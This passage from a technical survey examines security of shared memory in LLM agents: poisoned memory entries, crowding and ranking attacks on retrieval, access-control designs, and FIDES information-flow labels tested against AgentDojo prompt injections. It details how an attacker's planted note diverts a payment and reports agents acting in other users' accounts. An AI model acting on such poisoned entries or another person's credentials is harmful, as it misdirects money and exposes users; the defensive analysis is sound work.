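Yang and colleagues tried to remove the local conventions by having GPT-4o rewrite each interaction before it enters the shared memory. GPT-4o keeps the core task and removes personal preferences, special definitions and instructions about format or method. If it can't safely separate the task from the rest, it stores nothing. The table shows contamination rates with and without this rewriting.

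| Data | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |
| eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| Slack | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |

On Slack the memory is all conversation, so deleting the sentence that states a convention usually removes the convention. An EHRAgent entry also contains the code that answered the question, and the convention remains there. One user asked for only the size of the change in a patient's respiration. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest, when it should have compared the last reading with the first. The sanitiser deleted the user's remark but left the code. A later user who asked for the change got 26 instead of −1.

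In such cases, cleaning can make an entry more misleading. It replaces an unusual question with a plain one but keeps the code written to answer the original, so the question and code no longer match. Nothing in the text shows the model or a human reviewer that anything is missing.

A rounding rule may be a single function call, which a better sanitiser could find and delete, but a procedural convention can determine which tables the code joins and in what order it aggregates them, so no single line can be removed to eliminate it. Task difficulty also matters. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between 47% and 7% for transformations to MIMIC-III's 17 tables, which make it harder for the agent to write its own query, so it is more likely to copy an old one.

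### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated these tests on current models. Two related studies from autumn 2026 suggest that newer models often ignore other users' entries, but not reliably.

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that retrieve login details from a memory shared by 99 simulated users. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the retrieved notes included someone else's login. The agents seldom used it. DeepSeek Flash did so in at most 3 of 60 runs, depending on the wording of the notes, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30. The researchers then replaced the user's login for one app with another person's and presented it as the user's record. Each of seven models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.7, used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs.

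Writing the owner's name into otherwise identical notes cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. A tag at the end of a record was less dependable. It cut Grok 4.7's misuse from 28 runs to none, but Claude Sonnet 5's only from 31 to 28. When the notes named the wrong owner, much of the misuse returned.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested preferences, which are closer to the conventions above. It gave four models, including Gemini 3 Flash, other users' preferences with the source marked and an instruction not to apply them. An audit of the failed tasks confirmed that the agent had applied another user's preference in 3.45% of them on a benchmark of everyday services and 3.38% on a coding benchmark. The highest rate was 10.69%, for Gemma 4 on coding. These figures are not comparable with the 57–71% above, because the preferences came with labels and warnings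 and the rates cover only failed tasks. Still, labels that the model only reads did not prevent all contamination.

### Trusted but out of scope

Suppose Ben asks his company's assistant how much the company owes Northgate and tells it to leave out disputed invoices, because his purchasing report doesn't include them. The assistant stores the method. When Alice later asks the same question for the annual accounts, the assistant reuses the method and gives her a figure that is too low.

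The entry's label is {Ben}, and the company trusts Ben to influence payments, so a check on writers lets it through. Endorsement wouldn't help either, because if Alice asked Ben to confirm the method, he would truthfully say it was right. The entry is true but out of scope, meaning the agent has applied it to a situation for which it was never valid.

Noninterference from Ben to Alice would prevent the error, because it makes no distinction between honest and hostile influence, but it would also block Ben's useful entries. A more selective rule needs a label that records where an entry applies. Yang and colleagues propose tagging entries with their user, task and scope, and *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) adds the project, the supporting evidence and the time or version for which an entry holds. For Ben's method, the label might look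 like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Writers | {Ben} |
| Valid for | Ben |
| Task | Monthly purchasing report |
| What it settles | The meaning of "owes" |
| Valid until | The dispute with Northgate ends |
| Who set these limits | Ben |

The people for whom an entry is valid need not be the people who may see it. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, treat these as separate sets. If G(e) contains the combinations of user and agent for which entry e is valid, and D(e) those that may receive it without exposing its author's private information, then its audience has to satisfy

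Aud(e) ⊆ G(e) ∩ D(e).

Ben's method contains nothing secret, so D(e) could include Alice, but G(e) does not. In tests of a system built on this rule, agents followed 89% of users' earlier preferences about documents, compared with 15% when all users shared one store that received the same material. They also completed slightly more tasks, 89.8% compared with 86.9%. However, a language model decides how widely to share each lesson, and in 3.6% of probes, one user's preference still appeared in another's memory.

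Knowing the user is not enough, because even Ben may want disputed invoices included next week. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Hao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for teams of agents that learns when each memory should not be used. It replays a finished task with only one memory available and again with none, then compares the scores. If the memory did harm outside its recorded conditions, the system keeps the text and adds a situation in which to avoid it. If the memory did harm within those conditions, the system looks for a flaw in the text. This resembles the with-and-without test for contamination, but it requires a score for every task, which Alice's assistant lacks because nobody has noticed that the figure is wrong.

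Scope labels also need a rule for combined entries. According to Ding and colleagues, a write to shared memory may preserve or narrow an entry's scope, but must never silently widen it. If a scope is a set of situations, a summary of two entries is safe only in the situations that both scopes include, just as sets of permitted readers are intersected. Code that the agent copies from Ben's entry into a new one for Alice has to keep Ben's limits. After enough rewriting, the intersection may be empty, a form of label growth that leaves no situation where the entry is safe to use.

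Software can identify an entry's writer from the login, but the entry's scope depends on what the writer meant. The user who wrote "past 12 months" didn't say whether this was a personal habit or the hospital's definition. A cautious system would apply such an entry only to its writer until someone with the authority to widen its scope did so. That authority also matters for security, because attackers in the MURMUR attacks forge notices that a rule applies to all users.

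## Collaborative Memory: separate stores and rules on who may read what

The simplest way to protect Alice is to give each user a separate memory store. The assistant writes what it learns from Mallory into Mallory's store and reads only Alice's store when it works for Alice. No model has to judge whether a note looks suspicious, because Mallory's content cannot affect what the assistant does for Alice through memory, a property called noninterference.

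Alice's store starts out empty, so what the assistant does and writes during her first request depends only on that request and the model's random choices. During each later request, it depends only on her new message, what her store holds by then, and the model's random choices. If two histories differ only in what Mallory wrote, Alice's store therefore has the same probability of holding any given text at each point in both, and the assistant has the same probability of taking any given action for her.

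The argument covers only memory. If Mallory can get the assistant to edit a supplier record that it later looks up for Alice, Mallory can still influence what it does for Alice. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes a less obvious connection between users. Software that runs language models often caches intermediate results and reuses them when two requests begin with the same text. An attacker can infer what another user's prompt contained by trying guesses and observing which ones hit this cache, even if the two users' memories are separate.

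### What separate stores cost

Hu and colleagues, whose audit of misapplied preferences was described in the last section, also measured what users lose when they cannot learn from each other. Their system, ShareMem, gives each user separate private stores for preferences and experiences, plus access to a shared pool of experiences. An experience describes how to do a kind of task. After a task, a model updates the user's own experiences, replacing personal details with placeholders, and then merges the accepted changes into the pool. A pooled experience might include a step to look up the user's preferred naming style before writing code, but the style itself always comes from that user's own store.

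The table compares ShareMem with the same system without the pool. Mind2Web tests single steps on recorded websites, VitaBench 2.0 tests errands such as deliveries and travel, and MemoryCode tests whether code follows instructions from earlier sessions.

| Model | Mind2Web, steps correct | VitaBench 2.0, tasks completed | MemoryCode, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 43.1% → 47.2% | 26.9% → 29.1% | 66.4 → 69.3 |
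| DeepSeek v4-flash | 44.2% → 48.0% | 22.6% → 25.0% | 78.4 → 78.5 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 40.7% → 43.1% | 18.3% → 19.7% | 56.2 → 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.3% → 47.6% | 21.9% → 23.1% | 68.1 → 69.0 |

Sharing helped every model slightly on every benchmark, but the design of the Mind2Web test favoured it. The researchers gave all the training examples for a website to one simulated user and the test tasks for that site to another, so no user had experience of the site they were tested on. When the examples were spread so that users had experience of the site for about half of their tasks, the gain with Qwen fell from 4.1 points to 1.3, and when they had it for 99% of their tasks, the gain disappeared. A new employee would therefore lose more from separate stores than a colleague who has paid the same suppliers every week for years.

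A pool also makes the quality of other people's entries matter more. Replacing human demonstrations with recordings of an agent's own attempts lowered ShareMem's score on Mind2Web by 5.9 points, compared with 1.5 points for the version without a pool. Hu and colleagues caution that this does not prove private memory is more robust, since the private stores in that test held only experience from other websites. The weaker entries came from an agent that was trying to do the task, so a hostile contributor could presumably do more damage.

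Sharing preferences as well brought no benefit on average. A version that also retrieved other users' preferences, labelled with their source, completed fewer VitaBench tasks than ShareMem with all four models. On MemoryCode, Gemma scored higher with only the user's own preferences (56.9) than with everyone's preferences and experiences (50.1).

### How Collaborative Memory decides who may read an entry

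*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a middle ground between one memory store for everyone and a separate store for each user. Users call on several specialised agents. One graph records which agents each user may call, and another records which resources, such as databases and tools, each agent may use. Both graphs can change over time.

Each entry m carries a permanent record of when it arose, which user contributed it, which agents produced it, A(m), and which resources they used, R(m). Let A(u, t) be the agents that user u may call at time t, and R(a, t) the resources that agent a may use. While working for u, agent a may read m if

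A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t).

Suppose the company has a front-desk agent, open to staff and suppliers, and a payments agent that can open the ledger. Only the finance department may call the payments agent. An entry that the payments agent wrote from the ledger has A(m) = {payments} and R(m) = {ledger}. The payments agent can read the entry when working for Alice. The front-desk agent can't, even for Alice, because it has no access to the ledger, and Mallory can't reach the entry through any agent. If Alice changes departments and loses access to the payments agent, she can't read the entry from her next request onward, and nobody has to find and delete it. In Denning's terms, the two sets form a confidentiality label, and the subset relation determines where the entry may flow.

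The store has a private tier for each user and a shared tier. A write policy decides what goes into each tier and may redact or anonymise it first, and a read policy may trim or rewrite what an agent receives. In the experiments, GPT-4o rewrote entries before storage, and agents then received the stored text unchanged. For each query, the software picked some entries from the user's private tier and some from the shared tier, checking the shared entries against the access rule.

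The rules work only if the recorded sets are accurate. Suppose the payments agent reads the ledger entry from memory and writes a summary of it without opening the ledger again. If the software records only resources that the agent opened directly, R(m) is empty for the summary, and the front-desk agent may read the summary for Alice. To prevent this, the software has to add the sets of every entry the agent read to the sets of the new entry.

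*Entity-Collision* (2026) reports a related bug in a real memory system. When a model extracted facts from a user's notes, the software left each fact's owner field blank. The access rules treated a blank owner as the system, so a private remark about a meeting became system-wide memory. The developers found the error before it exposed any outside user and fixed it with one line of code that copies the note's owner to each fact.

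Rezazadeh and colleagues tested their design in three simulated settings. In the first, five users with full permissions asked questions about 609 news articles divided among six agents. When half the questions overlapped, sharing memory cut calls to the article databases by up to 61% compared with separate memories. Accuracy averaged above 90%, only slightly higher than without sharing, so the main benefit was less repeated work. In the second, four business roles had different permissions. Sharing again reduced calls, but the questions had no reference answers to score against. In the third, the researchers granted and then revoked permissions while users repeated 100 science questions. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and resources that the graphs allowed.

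Rezazadeh and colleagues promise "provable adherence" to changing policies. This can be proved for the subset check, because it is ordinary set arithmetic, but not for GPT-4o's redactions. The researchers acknowledge that the language models may occasionally breach policy.

### Every permission correct, and the money still gone

Collaborative Memory would not have saved Alice's payment. Here is what happens to Mallory's note when nobody has made a mistake in the permissions:

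| Step | Permission check | Writers who influenced the data |
|---|---|---|
| Mallory tells the front-desk agent about Northgate's new account | Suppliers may call this agent: pass | {Mallory} |
| The agent stores a note in the shared tier | The note contains no secrets: pass | {Mallory} |
| Alice asks the payments agent to pay Northgate, and it retrieves the note | {front desk} ⊆ {front desk, payments}, and no resources to check: pass | {Mallory} |
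| The payments agent sends the money | Alice may order payments, and the agent may make them: pass | {Alice, Mallory} |

An access log would look normal, because it records only what is in the first two columns. A permission determines whether an agent may read the note. After the agent reads it, nothing checks whether the account number in the payment came from the note.

The rule even makes Mallory's note one of the easiest entries to access. The note involved one agent and no resources, so its two sets are as small as they can be, and smaller sets pass the subset test for more readers. Far fewer readers can access an entry that Alice produces from the ledger. This makes sense for protecting secrets, because text from an unprivileged source seldom needs to be kept secret, but integrity requires keeping such text away from privileged agents. Biba's strict integrity policy would have stopped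 the payments agent from reading the note.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, describe the same gap in operating systems. When an agent has permission to write a file, a check on system calls can't detect that the contents came from a poisoned memory. They propose a memory that tracks the flow of information instead. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes who may read or write a memory from which memories should shape an agent's behaviour.

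Collaborative Memory records which user contributed each entry, but its read rule does not use that field. A company could add a condition that the payments agent reads only entries by finance and purchasing staff. Mallory's entries would then no longer reach that agent directly, but the agent also could not tell Alice about a delivery date that Mallory reported truthfully.

An indirect route would remain open, like the one through Carol's session after the MINJA attack. If the front-desk agent reads Mallory's note while summarising news about Northgate for Alice, the software stores the summary with Alice as the contributor, and the payments agent may read it. Closing this route requires labels that follow the data through the model call, which a system named FIDES adds.

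### Crowding out Alice's entries

Permissions can also fail to stop influence when Alice's agent never reads a word that Mallory wrote. Suppose Alice may read only her own entries, the search returns the five closest matches, and Mallory has stored five near-copies of the question that Alice is likely to ask:

| Place in the ranking | Entries | If software filters by owner after ranking | If software filters by owner before ranking |
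|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Mallory's near-copies | Removed | Never ranked |
| 6–10 | Alice's own notes on Northgate | Never returned | Returned as 1–5 |
| Alice receives | | Nothing | Her five notes |

Filtering after ranking keeps Mallory's text from the model, so it passes a test for leaks. But Mallory's entries have still crowded Alice's notes out of the results, perhaps including a warning that Northgate never changes banks by email. This is an implicit flow, as in Denning's example of the assignment that never ran. Fetching more candidates before filtering only means that Mallory needs more near-copies, 50 of them if the software fetches 50 candidates.

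To see why the order matters, write F(S) for the entries in a store S that Alice may read and Tₖ(S) for the k entries that score highest for her query. Let D be the entries that Mallory adds, none of which Alice may read. Filtering first gives

Tₖ(F(S ∪ D)) = Tₖ(F(S)),

because F removes all of D before the ranking starts. Filtering last gives F(Tₖ(S ∪ D)), which can be empty.

Other customers' documents can crowd out relevant results even without an attacker. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tested filtering after retrieval on artificial data in which different customers' documents closely resembled each other. The filter leaked nothing, but the share of relevant material found in the top five results fell from 100% with 100 text chunks in the store to 0.2% with 50,000. Databases that apply the filter during the search avoid this problem. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing*, a documentation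 page for a memory library, warns developers against filtering a limited page of results in their own code, because relevant entries go missing and such a filter is not an access boundary.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the common options. Filtering on owner or permission fields during the search is widely available, but it depends on accurate fields, and a policy change may require rewriting them for every chunk. Filtering the results after the search is the easiest to build but, according to the book, insufficient alone. Separate partitions are the strongest option, but they duplicate documents and their number can grow quickly, since ten users could in principle form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different audiences, each with its own partition.

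Entries that Alice may read can also crowd each other out, and filtering by owner doesn't prevent this. In ShareMem, private and pooled experiences compete for the same five places. For the version that shared preferences, Hu and colleagues reserved seven of ten places for the current user's entries. Without this reservation, fewer than two of the ten entries belonged to that user on average, and performance dropped. Collaborative Memory's separate quotas for the two tiers protect Alice's private entries in the same way, but Mallory's entries can still push out Ben's in the shared tier.

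### Influence through a shared index

The equation above holds only if an entry's score depends on nothing but the entry and the query. Many search systems calculate scores from statistics of the whole store. A common formula for keyword search, BM25, gives rare words more weight than frequent ones. If n of N entries contain a word, its weight is

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

Suppose the store has 100 entries, of which 5 contain "Northgate" and 20 contain "invoice", and Alice searches for both words. One of her notes contains only "Northgate" and another only "invoice". If all entries are equally long and use each word at most once, a note's score is simply the weight of the word it contains. Mallory then adds 100 entries of that length that mention Northgate but not invoices:

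| | Weight of "Northgate" | Weight of "invoice" | Alice's top result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.91 | 1.59 | Her note on Northgate |
| After | 0.64 | 2.28 | Her note on the invoice |

The software removed all of Mallory's entries before ranking, but Mallory still changed the order of Alice's own notes. If the agent reads only the top result, the new order can change what the agent does. Mallory can also affect the ranking through the average length of entries, which BM25 uses too.

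Other users' entries can also affect whether a vector search finds Alice's notes. To avoid comparing a query with every entry, an index may sort the vectors into clusters and search only the nearest ones. If everyone's entries determine the cluster centres, Mallory's can move a boundary so that one of Alice's notes falls in a cluster the search skips. Other indexes link each entry to its neighbours and follow the links, so a path to Alice's note may run through other people's entries. A store with a fixed capacity may also delete Alice's oldest notes to make room for Mallory's, and a routine that merges duplicates may keep Mallory's copy and discard hers.

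These effects are weaker and harder to aim than a false account number, and a company might reasonably accept some of them. Strict noninterference requires statistics, clusters, links and capacity limits that depend only on the entries each user may read. A separate index for each user provides this. So does an exact search that first filters out entries the user may not read and then uses a fixed scoring function, as long as deletion and merging also stay within each user's entries.

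### Secrets that reach the wrong store

The order of filtering matters less for confidentiality. As Lin and colleagues describe it, MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, traces leaks between simulated users to searches of a pooled store that return other people's entries. Partitioning the store, filtering by owner during the search, or checking ownership of the results each blocked that path. Checking ownership only after the search stops the leak, but other users' entries can still crowd Alice's out of the results.

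All three controls depend on entries being in the right place with the right owner. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models decide what to put in a shared store. Its 265 workplace scenarios specify which users may see each fact, and a violation occurs when a fact is put in a message or store that the wrong user's agent can read. With one GPT-5.6 Sol agent per user and no memory, violations affected 14.9–28.0% of protected facts, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. The range was 35.6–50.0% when each agent had a private store and access to a shared one.

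With memory, the agents also collected 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed and sent each other fewer messages. Gupta and colleagues conclude that many violations had moved from the messages into the memory. The rates count a fact as exposed if it reached the wrong store in any of three runs, whether or not anyone read it there. Even so, they are a reason to doubt any design in which a model chooses between a private and a shared tier.

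An agent that is shown another user's data can end up acting as that user. In the experiments with stored logins, So and colleagues tried 54 combinations of note style, query and search method. Another user's login turned up for 28.9% to 99.6% of the apps a task required, and only partitioning the store by user brought this to zero. In the stress test that presented another person's login as the user's own, 29 runs passed the benchmark's official check while acting in the wrong account. In one, the agent bought the right earbuds with a stranger's saved card, even though a tag named the card's owner.

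### Copilot Memory: shared facts that the agent checks against the code

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has a shared memory in public preview. GitHub's documentation describes two kinds of entry. User-level preferences, such as a personal coding style, affect only that user's sessions. Repository-level facts, such as build commands or conventions, are available to everyone who uses Copilot Memory on the same code repository. ShareMem similarly pools know-how and keeps preferences private.

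GitHub takes poisoning seriously. In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2026) named outdated, incorrect and maliciously injected memories as its biggest concern, and the company tested the system by planting facts that contradicted the code. Several rules in the documentation limit what a bad entry can do:

- Copilot creates a repository fact only in response to someone with write access to the repository.
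- Each fact cites the code that supports it. Before using the fact, Copilot checks the citation against the current branch and ignores the fact if the code no longer bears it out.
- Facts apply only within their own repository, and its owners can review and delete them.
- Copilot deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, although a successful check and use may restart the clock.

When a user saves an entry to Copilot memory, the prompt now shows whether all contributors will see it or only that user, according to GitHub's *Copilot memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026). The documentation for VS Code, an editor that includes Copilot, tells users to keep passwords and other secrets out of memory and to put the team's reviewed requirements in ordinary project files.

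Unlike any permission in Collaborative Memory, the citation check tests an entry's content against a source that has its own protection. People who can change that source could already do more harm than planting a memory would. The approach would suit Northgate's bank details only if the company had a verified register of suppliers' accounts, and then the payments agent could read the number from the register and ignore the note. A citation check also can't establish whether a fact applies to the task at hand. For example, a line of code may show that one test skips a security check, but that doesn't make skipping it a project convention.

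The condition on write access applies to whoever starts the work, who may not have written the text that Copilot reads. Many public projects accept pull requests (proposed changes) from strangers. A maintainer with write access may ask Copilot to review one, and according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot can store facts from pull requests that were never merged. GitHub relies on the citation check to make such facts harmless unless the current code supports them. Under Denning's rule, a fact from a stranger's pull request should carry the stranger's name as well as the maintainer's, however trustworthy the maintainer is.

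## FIDES: carrying labels through model calls

The payments agent in the last section had permission to read Mallory's note, and after that nothing tracked where the account number went. Tracking it requires labeling whatever the model writes next. Labeling the result of an ordinary program is easy because the code shows which inputs the result depends on. But a language model computes each token from all the tokens before it, and its output doesn't show which of them mattered.

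The only safe assumption is that everything in the context did. If the context holds texts x₁ to xₙ, and ℓ(x) is the label of x, then the label of the output y has to be

ℓ(y) = ℓ(x₁) ⊕ ℓ(x₂) ⊕ … ⊕ ℓ(xₙ).

This applies Denning's rule, treating the whole context as the input. The rule covers tool calls as well as prose, because a model requests a tool by writing text in a fixed format.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) accept this rule in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* and describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that works within it. FIDES is ordinary software that runs the loop between a model and its tools. It controls what the model reads rather than trying to work out which inputs influenced it.

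### Checking a tool call

FIDES attaches an integrity label and a confidentiality label to every message, tool result and tool argument. The integrity label can be either trusted or untrusted, or it can be a set of possible writers. The confidentiality label can be either public or secret, or it can be a set of permitted readers. Tools usually return structured data, so a label can apply to a single field. For example, the mail server may have authenticated an email's sender address, while the body could contain anything.

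In the simplest version, the software keeps one label for the whole conversation and joins the label of each new message to it. Whatever the model produces then carries the conversation's label. Before running a tool, the software checks the call against policies, of which two are basic:

- A sensitive action may go ahead only if the decision to call the tool and the arguments are all trusted.
- A call that sends data out may go ahead only if all the recipients are permitted readers of that data.

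The second policy also catches leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the assistant has read both, anything it writes has the reader set {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco on its own.

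The checks don't use a language model, so no wording in Mallory's note can change their result. But the default labels suit an agent with one user. Costa and colleagues assume that user messages are trusted and that attackers work through documents and websites. With a shared memory, the attacker can be a user, as Mallory is, and by default any note the agent wrote from her chat would start out trusted. FIDES allows other labels on messages, and a company with a shared memory has to use them.

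### Hiding text from the planner model

If each conversation has a single label, Alice loses access to the payment tool the first time a memory search returns Mallory's note. To avoid this, FIDES checks whether a tool result has a more restrictive label than the conversation. If it does, the software stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use the name as an argument in later calls, and the software fills in the text just before running them. The conversation keeps its label because the model has not read the text.

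This is enough for a request such as forwarding three emails to a colleague, where the right sequence of calls doesn't depend on what the emails say. But a model has to read the emails to summarise them, so FIDES borrows the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes it, a privileged model has the tools but never receives untrusted data, which goes instead to a quarantined model with no tools. The privileged model is the planner model, since it chooses the agent's next actions.

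In FIDES, the planner model sends a question and some variable names to the quarantined model. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label joins the conversation's label with the labels of all the variables involved. An instruction hidden in an email can still corrupt the answer, for example by making a summary empty, but it cannot call a tool or give the answer a less restrictive label. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep data between requests, also adds the label of the branch containing the question. If the program sends a question only because an untrusted value was "yes", the answer inherits that value's label.

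In the example of Alice's payment, the company trusts {Alice, Ben} to influence payments, so it starts her conversation with that label. A label may safely include unnecessary names, and if the conversation started with {Alice} alone, FIDES would hide Ben's notes too. The table shows what happens under two payment policies after a search returns Mallory's note.

| How the agent handles the note | Label of the decision to pay | Label of the account number | Policy that checks only the decision | Policy that checks both |
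|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner model reads it | {Alice, Ben, Mallory} | {Alice, Ben, Mallory} | Refuses | Refuses |
| It stays hidden, and the quarantined model extracts the number from it | {Alice, Ben} | {Alice, Ben, Mallory} | Pays Mallory | Refuses |
| It stays hidden, and the number comes from Ben's supplier register | {Alice, Ben} | {Alice, Ben} | Pays Northgate | Pays Northgate |

Hiding the note is dangerous if the policy ignores the account number's label. The planner model's decision to pay is trusted, but the payment goes to whatever account the variable contains. The policies in the FIDES experiments described below stopped injected instructions without checking tool arguments, but they would not protect Alice from a false account number.

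However, when the correct number is available elsewhere, hiding stops Mallory from holding up a competitor's payments with idle remarks. If the remarks stay in variables, they don't affect the conversation's label, and the payment goes through.

The search itself still lets other users influence the results. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, a tool's result carries the labels of everything the tool may read. A search of the whole shared memory may read every entry, so strictly, even Ben's note should come back labeled with everyone who ever wrote to the store. Labeling each entry separately is more useful, but those labels don't reflect Mallory's ability to crowd out Ben's entries or change their ranking. If the software removes other people's entries before the search, as recommended in the last section, the results can be labeled {Alice, Ben} without omitting anyone whose entries could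 have affected them.

### Letting the planner model learn a yes or no

Some plans do depend on untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the agent to check recent emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner model's next step depends on whether the emails contain a request. The planner could open the variable that holds the emails, but then the conversation would take on the emails' label, which would block the calendar tool.

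In FIDES's narrower method, the planner model sends the quarantined model a yes-or-no question. The software limits the reply to yes or no through constrained decoding, which rules out any token that doesn't fit a given format. The planner opens only the variable containing that answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the meeting details into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without opening it.

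The yes or no is still untrusted, but FIDES adds the answer's type to the label so a policy can treat it differently from free text. The types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no values to fixed lists of options to strings of any length. A policy might allow a sensitive action after the planner model has read an untrusted yes or no, but not after it has read an untrusted string. This amounts to a limited endorsement, since whoever wrote the emails can influence whether the meeting goes into the calendar but cannot give the planner model new instructions.

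The harm one answer can do depends on the question. "Has Northgate changed banks?" is riskier than "Does this email ask for a meeting?" Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their experiments because most of the benchmark tasks didn't need it, so the results below don't cover this part of the design.

### Why integrity gets the stronger guarantee

In a revised version of the paper, Costa and colleagues claim noninterference for integrity but only explicit secrecy, a weaker property, for confidentiality, because the two policies check different things.

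Comparing two runs that differ only in untrusted data shows why this holds for integrity. The paper assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. Until the planner model opens an untrusted variable, it has read the same trusted text in both runs, so it makes the same choices, including whether and when to open one. Once it does, the policy blocks every sensitive action in both runs. If the policy also requires trusted arguments, the agent carries out the same sensitive actions in each run.

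This argument covers only sensitive actions, so the answers Alice reads may still differ. For a shared memory, it also requires the policy to treat changes to trusted entries as sensitive. Suppose the assistant has read something by Mallory that persuades it to delete Ben's warning about changes of bank account. Ben's other entries keep their correct labels and none of Mallory's text remains, but the planner model lacks the warning in Alice's next conversation. The deletion is an implicit flow, and the argument holds across conversations only if the policy blocks it.

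Costa and colleagues reject a matching rule for confidentiality as too restrictive. Under such a rule, an agent that had read anything secret could do nothing that outsiders can observe, so an assistant that had opened one confidential file could not even send a supplier a routine reminder. Their confidentiality policy therefore checks the label of the data in a message, but not the label of the decision to send it.

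The remaining property is explicit secrecy. For a fixed sequence of steps, g(d) is the result of applying those steps to stored data d. If any two starting states d₁ and d₂ contain the same public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also contain the same public data. This means the steps may not copy secrets into public places. The definition does not cover which sequence of steps the agent chose.

Suppose the assistant reads a confidential memo about whether to drop Northgate as a supplier, then sends Northgate a standard reminder only if the company is keeping Northgate. The reminder contains nothing secret, so explicit secrecy holds whether or not it is sent, but Northgate can infer the decision from whether it arrives. Timing and the size of network messages can also leak information, and they are outside the security model.

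### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 36 attacker goals, such as diverting money. Each test pairs a user task with an attacker goal and places an injection in data the agent reads during the task. According to Invariant Labs, the benchmark has no fixed set of injections or defences, so researchers can keep trying new ones. In the FIDES tests, the attacker knew which tools the agent had.

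The table shows the results with GPT-4o. The basic agent puts everything in one conversation. The last four columns give the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
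| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent that also has policy checks. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completes about 50% of tasks and the basic agent about 42%. An agent without any defence completes 84%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model than GPT-4o, FIDES's lead was 16 points because o1 was better at using variables.

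Hiding text without policy checks let 21 injections through because the planner model could open a variable and follow the instructions it found. With checks on, the benchmark still counted a few attacks as successful. Costa and colleagues reviewed these by hand and excluded them because the policy had either blocked the tool or permitted the action. They also excluded attacks that altered text without changing what the agent did. Such attacks can matter for shared memory, since Alice might read the wrong account number in a poisoned summary.

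The labels in the test were also more accurate than a company could expect. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, so the zeros show that enforcement works when every dangerous field has the right label. AgentDojo doesn't test whether labels stay correct in a memory that many people write to for months.

Much of the lost utility comes from tasks whose next step depends on untrusted text. These make up about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks, but only 5% of the workspace tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy is meant to prevent. In other cases, GPT-4o confused variable names or made a needless call that lowered the conversation's integrity.

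One success was as worrying as the failures. A user asked the agent to change their password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the trusted amounts and dates but not the untrusted subject lines. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the subject line. The policy allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision. An assistant that can't see Mallory's entries may similarly act on incomplete information.

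### Fewer approvals

In practice, an agent that hits a policy violation can ask a person. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual comparison with an undefended agent is therefore unfair. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask for approval before most sensitive actions, so the undefended agent's 84% assumes that someone is available to approve everything. An agent with labels can tell which actions comply with the policy and carry those out without asking.

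Kolluri and colleagues, many of whom also worked on FIDES, reran AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini and allowed no approvals. An agent that needs approval for every sensitive action completed 24.3% of the tasks, the basic agent with labels completed 35.5%, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their system, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. It runs on top of FIDES, but its planner model receives the labels and policies and has to explain why it needs a variable before opening it.

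Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a variable's contents. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and made 19.2 requests to the user in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% and made 36.8. The tests assumed that users approve whatever is needed to finish a harmless task.

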